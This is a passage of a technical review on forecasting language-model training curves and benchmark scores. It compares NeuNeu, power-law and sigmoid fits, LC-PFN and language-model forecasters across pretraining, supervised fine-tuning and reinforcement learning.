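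| SocialIQA | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| WinoGrande | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Mean of the ten | 5.5 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

On MMLU, predicting each subject's average score in the training runs misses by only 3.9 points, probably because few of the models get far above chance. Overall, this baseline's error would be about 4.1, which makes the logistic curve's 3.56 less impressive. NeuNeu does clearly better than both. Repeating the last observed accuracy could also work well on tasks where accuracy barely changes, but Hu's team did not include that baseline.

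NeuNeu has the smallest error on every benchmark except BoolQ, where all the methods do badly. The swings between "yes" and "no" answers on that benchmark are hard to forecast from any history.

### How much the token probabilities add

Hu's team attributes about 90% of the improvement over the logistic curve to using a network that takes past accuracies as input, and the other 10% to adding token probabilities. The share from token probabilities rises to 18% if the ten benchmarks are weighted equally. On HellaSwag and PIQA, adding token probabilities cuts the error of the accuracy-only network by almost half.

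This suggests that a proxy metric would only modestly improve a good forecast from past accuracies, at least on benchmarks where early scores are already informative. The split is an imperfect guide, though, because the token probabilities were counted second, so the accuracies get credit for all the information the two share. The token probabilities also come from general web text, whereas a proxy uses solutions to the benchmark's own problems. On a hard benchmark where every early score is at chance, the accuracies would contain no trend, and token-level evidence might be the only evidence available. NeuNeu's tests cover only multiple-choice tasks, so they don't show whether the network could use token-level evidence on such a benchmark.

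Averaged token probabilities did not improve the forecasts. The network had a mean error of 2.8 points over the ten benchmarks when it received past accuracies and the average probability, compared with 2.1 points when it received accuracies alone. A proxy is also an average over tokens, but the tokens are more relevant, and the inner split can be used to choose the statistic. A direct test would be to give NeuNeu a proxy's history instead of the web-text probabilities and see whether the error falls.

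### Prediction intervals

A range can be more useful to a developer than a single number. If a run needs to reach 60% accuracy and the forecaster's 90th percentile is 57%, the forecast implies less than a 10% chance of success. That is a clearer reason to stop the run than a point forecast of 54%.

A predicted range is trustworthy only if it contains the true value about as often as it should. NeuNeu's interval from the 10th to the 90th percentile should contain 80% of the measured accuracies. It contained 77.6%, or 74.6% without the token probabilities. Patel's team gave no intervals for its curve fits, and it could not have checked whether an interval had the right width with only one test run.

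The 77.6% coverage is an average over all tasks and later checkpoints. Intervals could be too wide shortly after the window and too narrow at the end of the run, and still have good average coverage. Forecasts for checkpoints of the same run also tend to miss in the same direction, so the test contains far fewer independent outcomes than forecasts. Hu's team proposes adding conformal prediction, which adjusts the width of the intervals using errors on runs set aside. This can guarantee the average coverage only if the new run resembles those runs, which a developer training a much larger model on new data can't assume.

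### Choosing between runs

Many decisions only require knowing which of two runs will end up better. Hu's team tested how well NeuNeu and the logistic curve predicted which run in each pair of test runs would have the higher final accuracy on each task. Given the first 20% of each run, NeuNeu was right for 76.6% of pairs and the logistic curve for 63.7%, compared with 50% for guessing. The team doesn't report how often picking the run that was ahead at the 20% mark would have been right. That rule might work quite well, since the pairs include models of very different sizes.

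Stopping the runs with the lowest current accuracy works less well when learning curves cross often. In *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training*, Städeli, Meynent and colleagues (2026) compared this method with pruning by forecast accuracy in nine collections of image classifiers. They trained forecasters on completed runs, using past accuracies, losses and descriptions of each checkpoint's weights, and repeatedly stopped the runs with the lowest forecasts. In collections where the models ended with similar accuracies, pruning by current accuracy lost almost nothing. In more varied collections it sometimes discarded the model that would have finished best, while pruning by forecast final accuracy kept one almost as good. Descriptions of the weights improved both kinds of forecast they tried, which suggests that a checkpoint contains information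 about its future performance that its score does not.

### Measuring skill against the last observed value

*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark called Tea Leaves, which is based on the baseline missing from NeuNeu's tests. It contains 682 public training runs: 150 from pretraining, 150 from fine-tuning, 150 from reinforcement learning and 232 from individual users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face. A forecaster sees the first 20% of a run and predicts the training loss or reward at eight later points, from 30% to 100% of the run. It doesn't predict benchmark accuracy, so the results are evidence about extrapolating a proxy but not about converting it into a score.

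Losses and rewards have different units, so Zhao's team divides the forecast's mean absolute error on each run by the error from repeating the last observed value. It then takes the geometric mean of these ratios, R, and defines the skill score as

S = 1 − R.

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, the baseline of repeating the last value has a skill of 0, and anything worse is negative. If a forecast has a quarter of the baseline's error on one run and one and a half times its error on another, the geometric mean is √(0.25 × 1.5), or 0.61, and the skill is 1 − 0.61, or 0.39. The geometric mean keeps one run with a large scale from dominating, and halving the error on one run cancels out doubling it on another.

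The table shows skill on loss curves from pretraining and fine-tuning, and on reinforcement-learning runs, most of which log a reward. The language models were also given each run's settings, a description of the run and parts of its code.

| Forecaster | Loss curves | Reward curves |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| LC-PFN | 0.62 | 0.13 |
| NeuNeu without token probabilities, retrained on losses | 0.28 | not tested |
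| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.61 | −0.15 |

The power law is clearly useful on losses, but its error is still more than half the baseline's. LC-PFN does better, even though one of its three curve families is the same power law, probably because its prior makes extreme ceilings improbable when ten noisy points can't rule them out. The power law had the smaller error on one of the three pretraining sources, though.

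Rewards are much noisier than losses, and on reward curves the power law is hardly better than repeating the last value. The best language model, Claude Opus 5, did considerably better. Part of its lead came from the text, since its score fell from 0.43 to 0.33 without it. On loss curves, it scored higher when given only the numbers, at 0.71.

NeuNeu's low score is weak evidence against the original model. Zhao's team had to train its own copy, used only 89 runs to train it, and had it predict loss instead of accuracy. But the result shows that a network trained on a small set of past runs can forecast less accurately than one trained on well-chosen artificial curves.

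### The value of closely related runs

The skill of a forecaster trained on past runs depends heavily on how similar those runs are to the new one. Zhao's team tried a simple method that takes the five past runs whose beginnings are most similar to the new run's and averages how they continued. Its skill on loss curves was 0.85 when the past runs included others from the same sweep, meaning a series of runs that differ only in settings such as the learning rate. Its skill fell to 0.57 without runs from that sweep, and to 0.38 without any runs from the same source. LC-PFN scored 0.62 without using any past runs.

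Six NeuNeu test runs differ from training runs mainly in their random seed, so they are close to the first of these situations. The runs on a new corpus and from other model families are a better guide to what a developer could expect on an unfamiliar model.

Related runs also help a language model that has had no special training. Zhao's team searched a database of 1,726 runs for the three with the most similar settings, excluding runs from the same sweep, and added their full curves to the prompt. This cut GPT-5.6 Sol's error on loss curves by 39%. A database of only 17 runs gave no clear improvement, because its closest runs were less similar. A relative of LC-PFN given the same three runs and the settings reached a skill of 0.82, compared with 0.80 for the language model, so the past runs seem to have mattered more than the type of forecaster.

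A language model can also use information about changes that have not happened yet, which a fitted curve cannot. Zhao's team trained 72 small models, varying the learning rate, the length of the final decay, and whether a code change froze part of the network. The decay and the code change took effect only after the first 20% of training. Given a description of each run, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both correctly predicted which run would end with the lower loss in all 36 pairs that differed in the code change. Choosing the current leader, the run with the lower loss at the time of the forecast, was right in 46% of those pairs. In 33 pairs that differed in the length of the decay, Claude Opus 5 was right 73% of the time, while choosing the current leader was right 45% of the time.

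The experiment used models with 124 million parameters, and freezing part of a network worsens its performance by a fairly predictable amount. Even so, it addresses a weakness of power laws, which can go wrong when the learning rate falls late in training, because the forecaster can take account of the planned schedule. A network like NeuNeu gets some of this information indirectly, from the training curves it learned from. Those curves include any late gains, so it could learn their usual size, but it would be wrong about a run with an unusual schedule.

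### Runs that fail

Predicting that a run is about to fail is harder than forecasting an ordinary run. Zhao's team collected 100 failed runs, including some where the loss jumped and never recovered or the reward collapsed, and matched each with two healthy runs. The best language models rated a failing run as more likely to fail than a healthy one about 73% of the time when the log excerpt they saw ended 2% of the training budget before the failure. This fell to between 61% and 67% when the excerpt ended 10% before it. LC-PFN scored about 50% at both distances, as expected from guessing.

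A developer needs a monitor that raises an alarm when a run is failing, rather than one that only ranks runs by risk. At a rate of one false alarm for every five healthy runs, the best general-purpose monitor, a set of decision trees using statistics of the curve, caught 41% of the failures. The language models caught between 22% and 36%. The trees saved an average of 20% of the budget on each failing run, but their false alarms would have wasted an average of 17% on each healthy one. Most runs in most training programmes are healthy, so acting on every alarm would probably waste more compute than it saved.

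Extrapolating a power law fitted to a proxy also depends on training continuing normally. A close fit at step 80,000 does not make a later collapse less likely.

### Why the headline errors cannot be ranked

NeuNeu's mean error of 1.99 points and the proxy method's 2.4 points come from very different tests, so the lower figure doesn't show that NeuNeu is more accurate.

| | Proxy method | NeuNeu | Tea Leaves |
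|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity predicted | accuracy, 10 benchmarks | accuracy, 66 tasks | training loss or reward |
| Runs in the test | 1 | 18 | 682 |
| Share of the run observed | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| Longest horizon | 18-fold | 5-fold | 5-fold |
| Points scored | the final checkpoint | every later checkpoint | eight later points |
| Inputs from the run | early accuracies, proxy values | early accuracies, token probabilities | early losses or rewards, sometimes settings and code |
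| Completed runs used for training | none | 144 | depends on the forecaster |
| Error measure | absolute error | mean absolute error | error relative to repeating the last value |

If checkpoints are evenly spaced, the ones NeuNeu predicted lie on average at 60% of the run, which is only three times as far as its window, not five. The proxy method had to predict a single point 18 times as far, but it probably used the proxy value measured there, whereas NeuNeu used no measurements from after its window.

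The Tea Leaves experiments show how much the length of the observed window matters. Zhao's team varied the share of each run used for the forecast, keeping the same 100 pretraining and fine-tuning runs. Errors in the table are scaled so that repeating the value at the 20% mark gives an error of 1.

| Forecaster | 5% observed | 10% observed | 20% observed | 50% observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the last value | 2.80 | 1.77 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
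| LC-PFN | 2.13 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.90 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.14 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.67 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.15 |

LC-PFN's error is about four times as large with 5% of the run as with 20%, while Claude Opus 5's is less than twice as large. These are errors in forecasting loss, so the ratios don't apply directly to accuracy. But 5% is close to the 6% in Patel's 18-fold test, and the results give no reason to expect NeuNeu's error to stay at 2 points with so little of the run.

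Even errors reported for the same benchmark can measure different things. On MMLU, the proxy method missed by 0.1 points on a single score for all 14,042 questions. NeuNeu missed by 2.0 points on average across separate subjects with about 250 questions each. At 30% accuracy, a score on 250 questions has a standard error of 2.9 points, so part of NeuNeu's error is probably noise that would average out if the subject scores were combined before computing the error.

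The skill score would make the comparison easier, because it adjusts for how much accuracy changes after the window. An error of 2 points is excellent when accuracy has yet to rise by 20 points, but useless when it has yet to rise by only 2. Patel's team could compute the skill score from the accuracies at step 80,000 and at the end of the run. A direct comparison would also need little computation. LC-PFN and NeuNeu would forecast OLMo-3-7B's final accuracies from its early ones, and their errors could be compared with those of a proxy forecast that uses only data from before step 80,000.

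## Extrapolating through post-training

Developers usually follow pretraining with post-training, which teaches a model to follow instructions or to reason at length before it answers. Patel and colleagues tested whether a proxy metric still follows a power law during post-training, using OLMo-3-7B-Think, the reasoning model that the Allen Institute built from OLMo-3-7B. Their forecasts were mostly accurate, but the checkpoints come from supervised fine-tuning, the part of post-training most like pretraining, so the result may not carry over to reinforcement learning.

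### The test on OLMo-3-7B-Think

Patel's team fitted power laws to proxy values up to step 22,000 and predicted the values at step 40,000, a horizon of 1.8. They again chose each proxy with the inner split. They tested five of the six reasoning benchmarks, leaving out SuperGPQA, on which the model hardly improved. The mean NMAE (the error as a share of the proxy's range) was 0.038.

AIME's error was much larger, at 0.110, and the published averages do not quite agree. The main text gives 0.038 as the mean error over the benchmarks tested, while the appendix describes AIME's error as "roughly three times" the average of the other four. If 0.038 covered all five, the other four would average 0.020, and AIME's error would be more than five times that. The two statements agree if 0.038 excludes AIME, since 0.110 is 2.9 times 0.038. The mean of all five would then be 0.052.

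An error of 0.038 is less impressive over such a short horizon than over a long one. Suppose the first checkpoint was at step 1,000. About 10% of the total rise would then occur between steps 22,000 and 40,000 under a power law with an exponent of 0.3, and about 7% with an exponent of 0.5. Predicting no further change would therefore give an NMAE of 0.07 to 0.10. The forecasts on the other four benchmarks probably beat that baseline, but the AIME forecast may not have.

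Patel's team attributes the AIME error to the benchmark's difficulty and small size, but these can't fully explain it, because AIME had the smallest error in the pretraining test, at 0.007. The proxy may have covered a narrower range during post-training, in which case the same noise would produce a larger NMAE.

### Which stage the checkpoints come from

Ettinger and colleagues trained the Think model in three stages. The first, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trained the model to predict the tokens of example answers, many with long reasoning traces. The second, direct preference optimisation (DPO), used pairs of answers to the same prompt and made the better answer more probable relative to the worse one. In the third, reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own answers and learned from their grades.

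Patel's team must have used checkpoints from SFT, the only stage long enough to have a step 22,000 or 40,000. SFT processed 45.4 billion tokens in batches of about 1 million, or roughly 45,000 steps. DPO used 150,000 pairs in batches of 128, which is fewer than 1,200 steps. For the reinforcement-learning stage, the example checkpoint in Ai2's model card, *OLMo 3 7B Think*, is from step 1,375. According to *OLMo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT Training Checkpoints*, which describes a related set of checkpoints, later training started from the Think checkpoint at step 42,856. If that was the end of SFT, the forecast ran from about halfway through the stage to 93% of the way.

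SFT uses the same next-token objective as pretraining, and its data resemble the expert solutions the proxies are based on, so training improves almost directly what the proxies measure. This makes the result less surprising. As with the midtraining data, the proxies could also rise merely because the model learns the style of the traces.

Patel's team checked whether the proxies track performance by comparing them with accuracy across the post-training checkpoints. The Spearman correlation averaged 0.84 over the five benchmarks, with 0.91 on USACO and 0.83 on HMMT. These are high, but accuracy and the proxy both tend to rise during training, so they would correlate even if they were otherwise barely related. If a proxy rises at every checkpoint, it ranks the checkpoints in the same order as the step number, so the step number would have exactly the same Spearman correlation with accuracy.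 A better check would test whether the proxy predicts departures from the trend, such as a checkpoint that scores unusually well for its stage of training.

### Scores after SFT ends

A forecast for the end of SFT can still be far from the released model's score. Ai2 gives the scores after each stage.

| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 62.7 | 64.6 |
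| OMEGA (mathematics) | 45.0 | 40.5 | 37.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v3 (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| GPQA | 45.8 | 48.6 | 46.2 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 66.5 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 88.2 |

The two later stages raised AIME by 7 points and lowered OMEGA by about as much, although both are mathematics benchmarks. Nearly all of the LiveCodeBench gain came from DPO, while IFEval improved only during reinforcement learning. A curve fitted to SFT checkpoints cannot predict either gain.

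Ettinger's team found that further SFT on reasoning traces from Qwen3 32B, a stronger model, made their SFT model worse, so more of the same training would not have produced these gains. The same kind of traces helped in DPO, where the team paired them with worse answers from a model with 0.6 billion parameters. A proxy that measured agreement with expert traces might well have kept rising during the extra SFT while the model's scores fell.

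DPO also improves performance only up to a certain amount of training, which depends on the task, and then makes it worse. A power law that only rises can't predict when to stop training.

### Why reinforcement learning may need a different curve

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem instead of imitating given text. A program or another model grades the answers, and the training algorithm makes the higher-graded ones more probable. Researchers usually track the pass rate, the share of answers that are correct.

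In Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, the pass rate follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ the pass rate at the start, and A the ceiling. The run has made half of its total gain when C reaches C_mid, and B sets how steep the rise is. Apart from the notation, this is the sigmoid that Patel's team fitted to pretraining steps. The power law for the same quantity would be

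R(C) = a − b C^(−c).

The two formulas nearly coincide late in a run. When C is much larger than C_mid, the sigmoid is approximately

R(C) ≈ A − (A − R₀) · C_mid^B · C^(−B),

which is a power law with ceiling A and exponent B. They differ early on. Under a power law, each doubling of compute adds less than the one before, from the very start. Under a sigmoid the gains grow until C_mid and only then begin to shrink.

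A power law fitted before the gains have shrunk much will therefore overestimate the ceiling. The example here is a sigmoid that starts at 0.25, has a ceiling of 0.65 and reaches its midpoint at 4,000 GPU-hours, with B = 1. The last column gives the ceiling of the power law that passes exactly through the latest three points.

| GPU-hours | Pass rate | Gain from the last doubling | Ceiling of the power law |
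|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.383 | | |
| 4,000 | 0.450 | 0.067 | |
| 8,000 | 0.517 | 0.067 | none |
| 16,000 | 0.570 | 0.053 | 0.78 |
| 32,000 | 0.606 | 0.036 | 0.68 |
| 64,000 | 0.627 | 0.021 | 0.66 |

At 8,000 GPU-hours, the last two gains are equal, so the fitted curve would rise without limit. As training continues, the estimated ceiling falls towards the true one, but it becomes accurate only when little improvement remains.

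Khatri and colleagues found an error of this kind in a real run. A power law fitted between 1,500 and 50,000 GPU-hours predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem (a ceiling of 1.0), but the run levelled off near 0.65. They found sigmoid fits much more robust and stable.

### How far the sigmoid fits reached

Khatri's team used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to compare training methods and combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. They then fitted the sigmoid to the early part of several runs and compared the extrapolated curve with the rest of each run.

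| Run | Fitted up to (GPU-hours) | Extended to (GPU-hours) | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, main run | 50,000 | 100,000 | 2.0 |
| Llama-4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model | 16,000 | 45,000 | 2.8 |
| 8 billion parameters, variants of the recipe | 8,000 | 16,000 | 2.0 |

The two long runs followed their extrapolated curves closely. All these fits left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours because including the earliest measurements made the fits less stable, as it does when fitting pretraining loss.

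The Scout forecast is the harder test because its window ended much earlier. Doubling the compute of a run already near its ceiling changes accuracy little. On the example curve above, going from 50,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours adds only 1.4 points, so repeating the last measured value would also have been a good forecast.

The target was also easier to predict than a benchmark score. Khatri's team measured the pass rate on 1,000 problems held out from the training set, sampling 16 answers to each, so the test problems were like the training problems and the measurements had little noise. AIME is far smaller, and most developers don't train on it. The team saw a consistent upward trend on AIME 2024, but its sigmoid forecasts were for the held-out problems.

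The extrapolations by Khatri's team matched later results for the stable recipes, but some of the methods they tried became unstable beyond about 4,000 GPU-hours. On the broader collection of reward curves in the Tea Leaves benchmark, a power law was hardly better than repeating the last value.

The ceiling also depends on seemingly minor technical choices. Computing the model's final layer with more precise arithmetic raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The loss function and batch size also changed it, while several other popular changes mainly affected how quickly the run approached it. A fitted ceiling therefore applies only to one model trained with one recipe, and a developer who changes the recipe partway through needs a new forecast.

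### Equally good fits that later disagree

The sigmoid has a rival even simpler than the power law. In Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, the alternative is a straight line against the logarithm of compute,

R(C) = R₀ + B_lin log(C/C_ref),

where B_lin is the slope and C_ref is the compute at which the line crosses the starting score. It has no ceiling, so it must fail eventually, but most reinforcement-learning runs stop before they reach a clear plateau.

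Cheng's team trained one copy of Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and a second copy on the same problems plus 5,000 programming problems. They fitted a sigmoid and a straight line to each run's scores on five benchmarks up to step 200, then continued both runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Up to step 200, the two curves were often almost indistinguishable. Across the ten combinations of run and benchmark, R² ranged from 0.86 to 0.99 for the sigmoid and from 0.84 to 0.98 for the straight line.

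After step 200, neither the straight line nor the sigmoid was consistently better. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line. Adding programming problems, which made the training set about a tenth larger, caused the run to level off, and the sigmoid then followed it better on MATH500, AIME, a planning benchmark called ACPBench, and the average score.

The line and the sigmoid can give very different forecasts even for a single doubling of compute. On AIME 2024, the run with programming problems scored 46.2% at step 200. The fitted line adds 6.6 points per doubling, so it would put the score at about 53% after one more doubling, while the fitted sigmoid has a ceiling of 46.6%.

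The sigmoid's ceiling isn't reliable either. For the mathematics-only run, the estimated ceilings on MATH500 and LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, were both 1.0, the highest value the fit allowed. Khatri's team got the same implausible result from the power law. For the other run, Cheng and colleagues fitted the same LiveCodeBench scores twice and got a ceiling of 48.5% when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0% when they counted training steps.

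Cheng's team also derived both curves from a simplified model in which reinforcement learning makes a language model use successful strategies more often. Each formula is a good approximation over a limited range of compute, which explains why both fit well early. The derivation doesn't justify relying on either formula far outside the fitted range, and the team warns that the coefficients don't establish long-run ceilings.

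Forecasts were more reliable for mathematics, which both runs trained on, than for programming or planning. The average over benchmarks was also smoother than the individual scores, so a forecast of a single score is likely to have a larger error than a plot of the average suggests.

### Whether a proxy would work during reinforcement learning

A proxy metric could in principle replace the pass rate in these fits, with the same advantages as in pretraining. But reinforcement learning doesn't train a model to agree with an expert's text, so accuracy and agreement could become less correlated.

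Cheng's team found some evidence that they might. For each of 240 questions, the team compared the strategies in 16 answers from the base model with those in 16 from the mathematics-trained model. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

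On one programming problem, all 16 answers from the base model compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the 16 answers after training used binary search, which is faster. If the expert solution compared pairs directly, the trained model's predictions might agree with it less, even though the model has a better method. The effect may be small, because the model is given the expert's earlier steps and can infer the approach from them. Averaging over experts who solve the problem differently would reduce it further. Patel's test can't settle the question, since its checkpoints come from SFT.

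### From a base checkpoint to a post-trained score

A forecast of the post-trained score would be most useful during pretraining, when a developer can still change course. Forecasting it then is harder than extrapolating either stage alone, because the score depends on training that hasn't happened yet.

The scores of Qwen3-14B-Base before and after three kinds of post-training show how much the results depend on the method. One of the three, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), used 40,000 mathematics solutions from Qwen3-32B.

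| Benchmark | Before | Mathematics RL | Mathematics and programming RL | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 14.3 | 33.1 | 46.2 | 63.0 |
| LiveCodeBench | 29.4 | 35.3 | 36.7 | 18.8 |
| CoQA (questions in a conversation) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 61.1 | 1.6 |

No forecast from the base model alone could be right for all three post-trained versions. The best recipe for AIME was also the worst for the other two benchmarks.

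The jump on CoQA suggests why base scores can be misleading. Training on mathematics problems is unlikely to have taught the model much about conversations. The base model probably understood many of the passages but did not answer in the format the scoring rules required. Formatting can also hurt a trained model. In one test of tool use, the base model wrote a single correct command. The mathematics-trained model wrote the same command but failed because it then added made-up tool replies and repeated its request. Coding agents are likely to be an extreme case because they must issue a long series of correctly formatted commands, and a base model can fail at the first one however well it understands the code.

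A model with higher base scores can even end up behind after post-training. Cheng's team gave Gemma-3-12B-IT the same reinforcement learning on mathematics as Qwen. Gemma started ahead of Qwen on all four mathematics benchmarks and finished behind it on each. The order reversed on nine of the 18 benchmarks overall, including all seven in mathematics and programming. This is only one pair of models, and the comparison is not ideal because Gemma-3-12B-IT had already been through instruction training while the Qwen model had not.

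Perplexity is an unreliable substitute. It is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, so it ranks models exactly as loss does. For the 18 unrelated post-trained models that Patel and colleagues ranked, the correlation between web-text loss and accuracy was 0.36. If the data are roughly normal, ranking by loss would put about 38% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 50% for guessing. Patel and colleagues also cite a machine translation study by Isik and others, in which pretraining loss could keep improving while translation quality got worse.

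### Repeated attempts and trial runs

If reinforcement learning mainly makes a model's occasional successes more frequent, the base model's pass@k might predict its score after training. Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. As a rough check, the table uses figures from Cheng's team to compare each model's pass@4 before mathematics training with its pass@1 afterwards.

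| Benchmark | Qwen before, 1 attempt | Qwen before, 4 attempts | Qwen after, 1 attempt | Gemma before, 1 attempt | Gemma before, 4 attempts | Gemma after, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0 | 86.2 | 87.1 | 81.3 | 87.6 | 82.7 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 | 32.3 | 33.5 | 24.4 | 39.3 | 27.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 | 22.8 | 24.0 | 18.1 | 27.3 | 20.5 |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 9.1 | 11.4 | 7.3 |
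| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7 | 32.3 | 25.8 | 23.3 | 34.1 | 21.2 |
| GPQA | 36.7 | 69.1 | 46.0 | 39.0 | 64.5 | 38.6 |

Qwen's score with four attempts before training is within 1.3 points of its score after training on four of the six benchmarks. The match is poor on GPQA, probably because it is multiple choice and extra attempts give the model extra guesses. For Gemma, the prediction fails on every benchmark, usually by 5 points or more, and its earlier instruction training may already have produced most of the easy gains. The number of attempts was also chosen in hindsight, so the Qwen result justifies testing the idea on other base models but does not establish a forecasting method.

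A more direct approach is to post-train an early base checkpoint and test the result. Ettinger and colleagues used a similar method to choose their midtraining data, judging candidate mixtures partly by how well the resulting models responded to post-training. They also tested reinforcement-learning datasets on an intermediate SFT checkpoint and watched benchmark trends over the first 500 to 1,000 steps.

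Such trials take little compute for SFT. The full SFT run uses 45.4 billion tokens, less than 1% of the 5.93 trillion used in pretraining, so a developer could fine-tune copies of several early checkpoints and fit a curve to their scores. Fine-tuned copies may also rise above chance earlier than the base model does, which would supply the early scores needed to fit a predictor-accuracy curve. Patel's team describes related work from 2024 by Snell and others, who fine-tuned small models to shift the point at which an ability appears and fitted a law to that shift.

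Trials with reinforcement learning take more compute because the model writes long answers throughout training. For the 7-billion-parameter Think model, Ettinger's team used about 14 times as much compute to generate answers as to update the weights. The original run took about 15 days, and a repeat with faster software took 6. A developer could shorten the trials and extrapolate each one, but would then depend on the same uncertain curves. The gain from post-training an early checkpoint may also differ from the gain at the end of pretraining, so the trials need to cover several checkpoints to show whether the gain grows or shrinks as pretraining continues.
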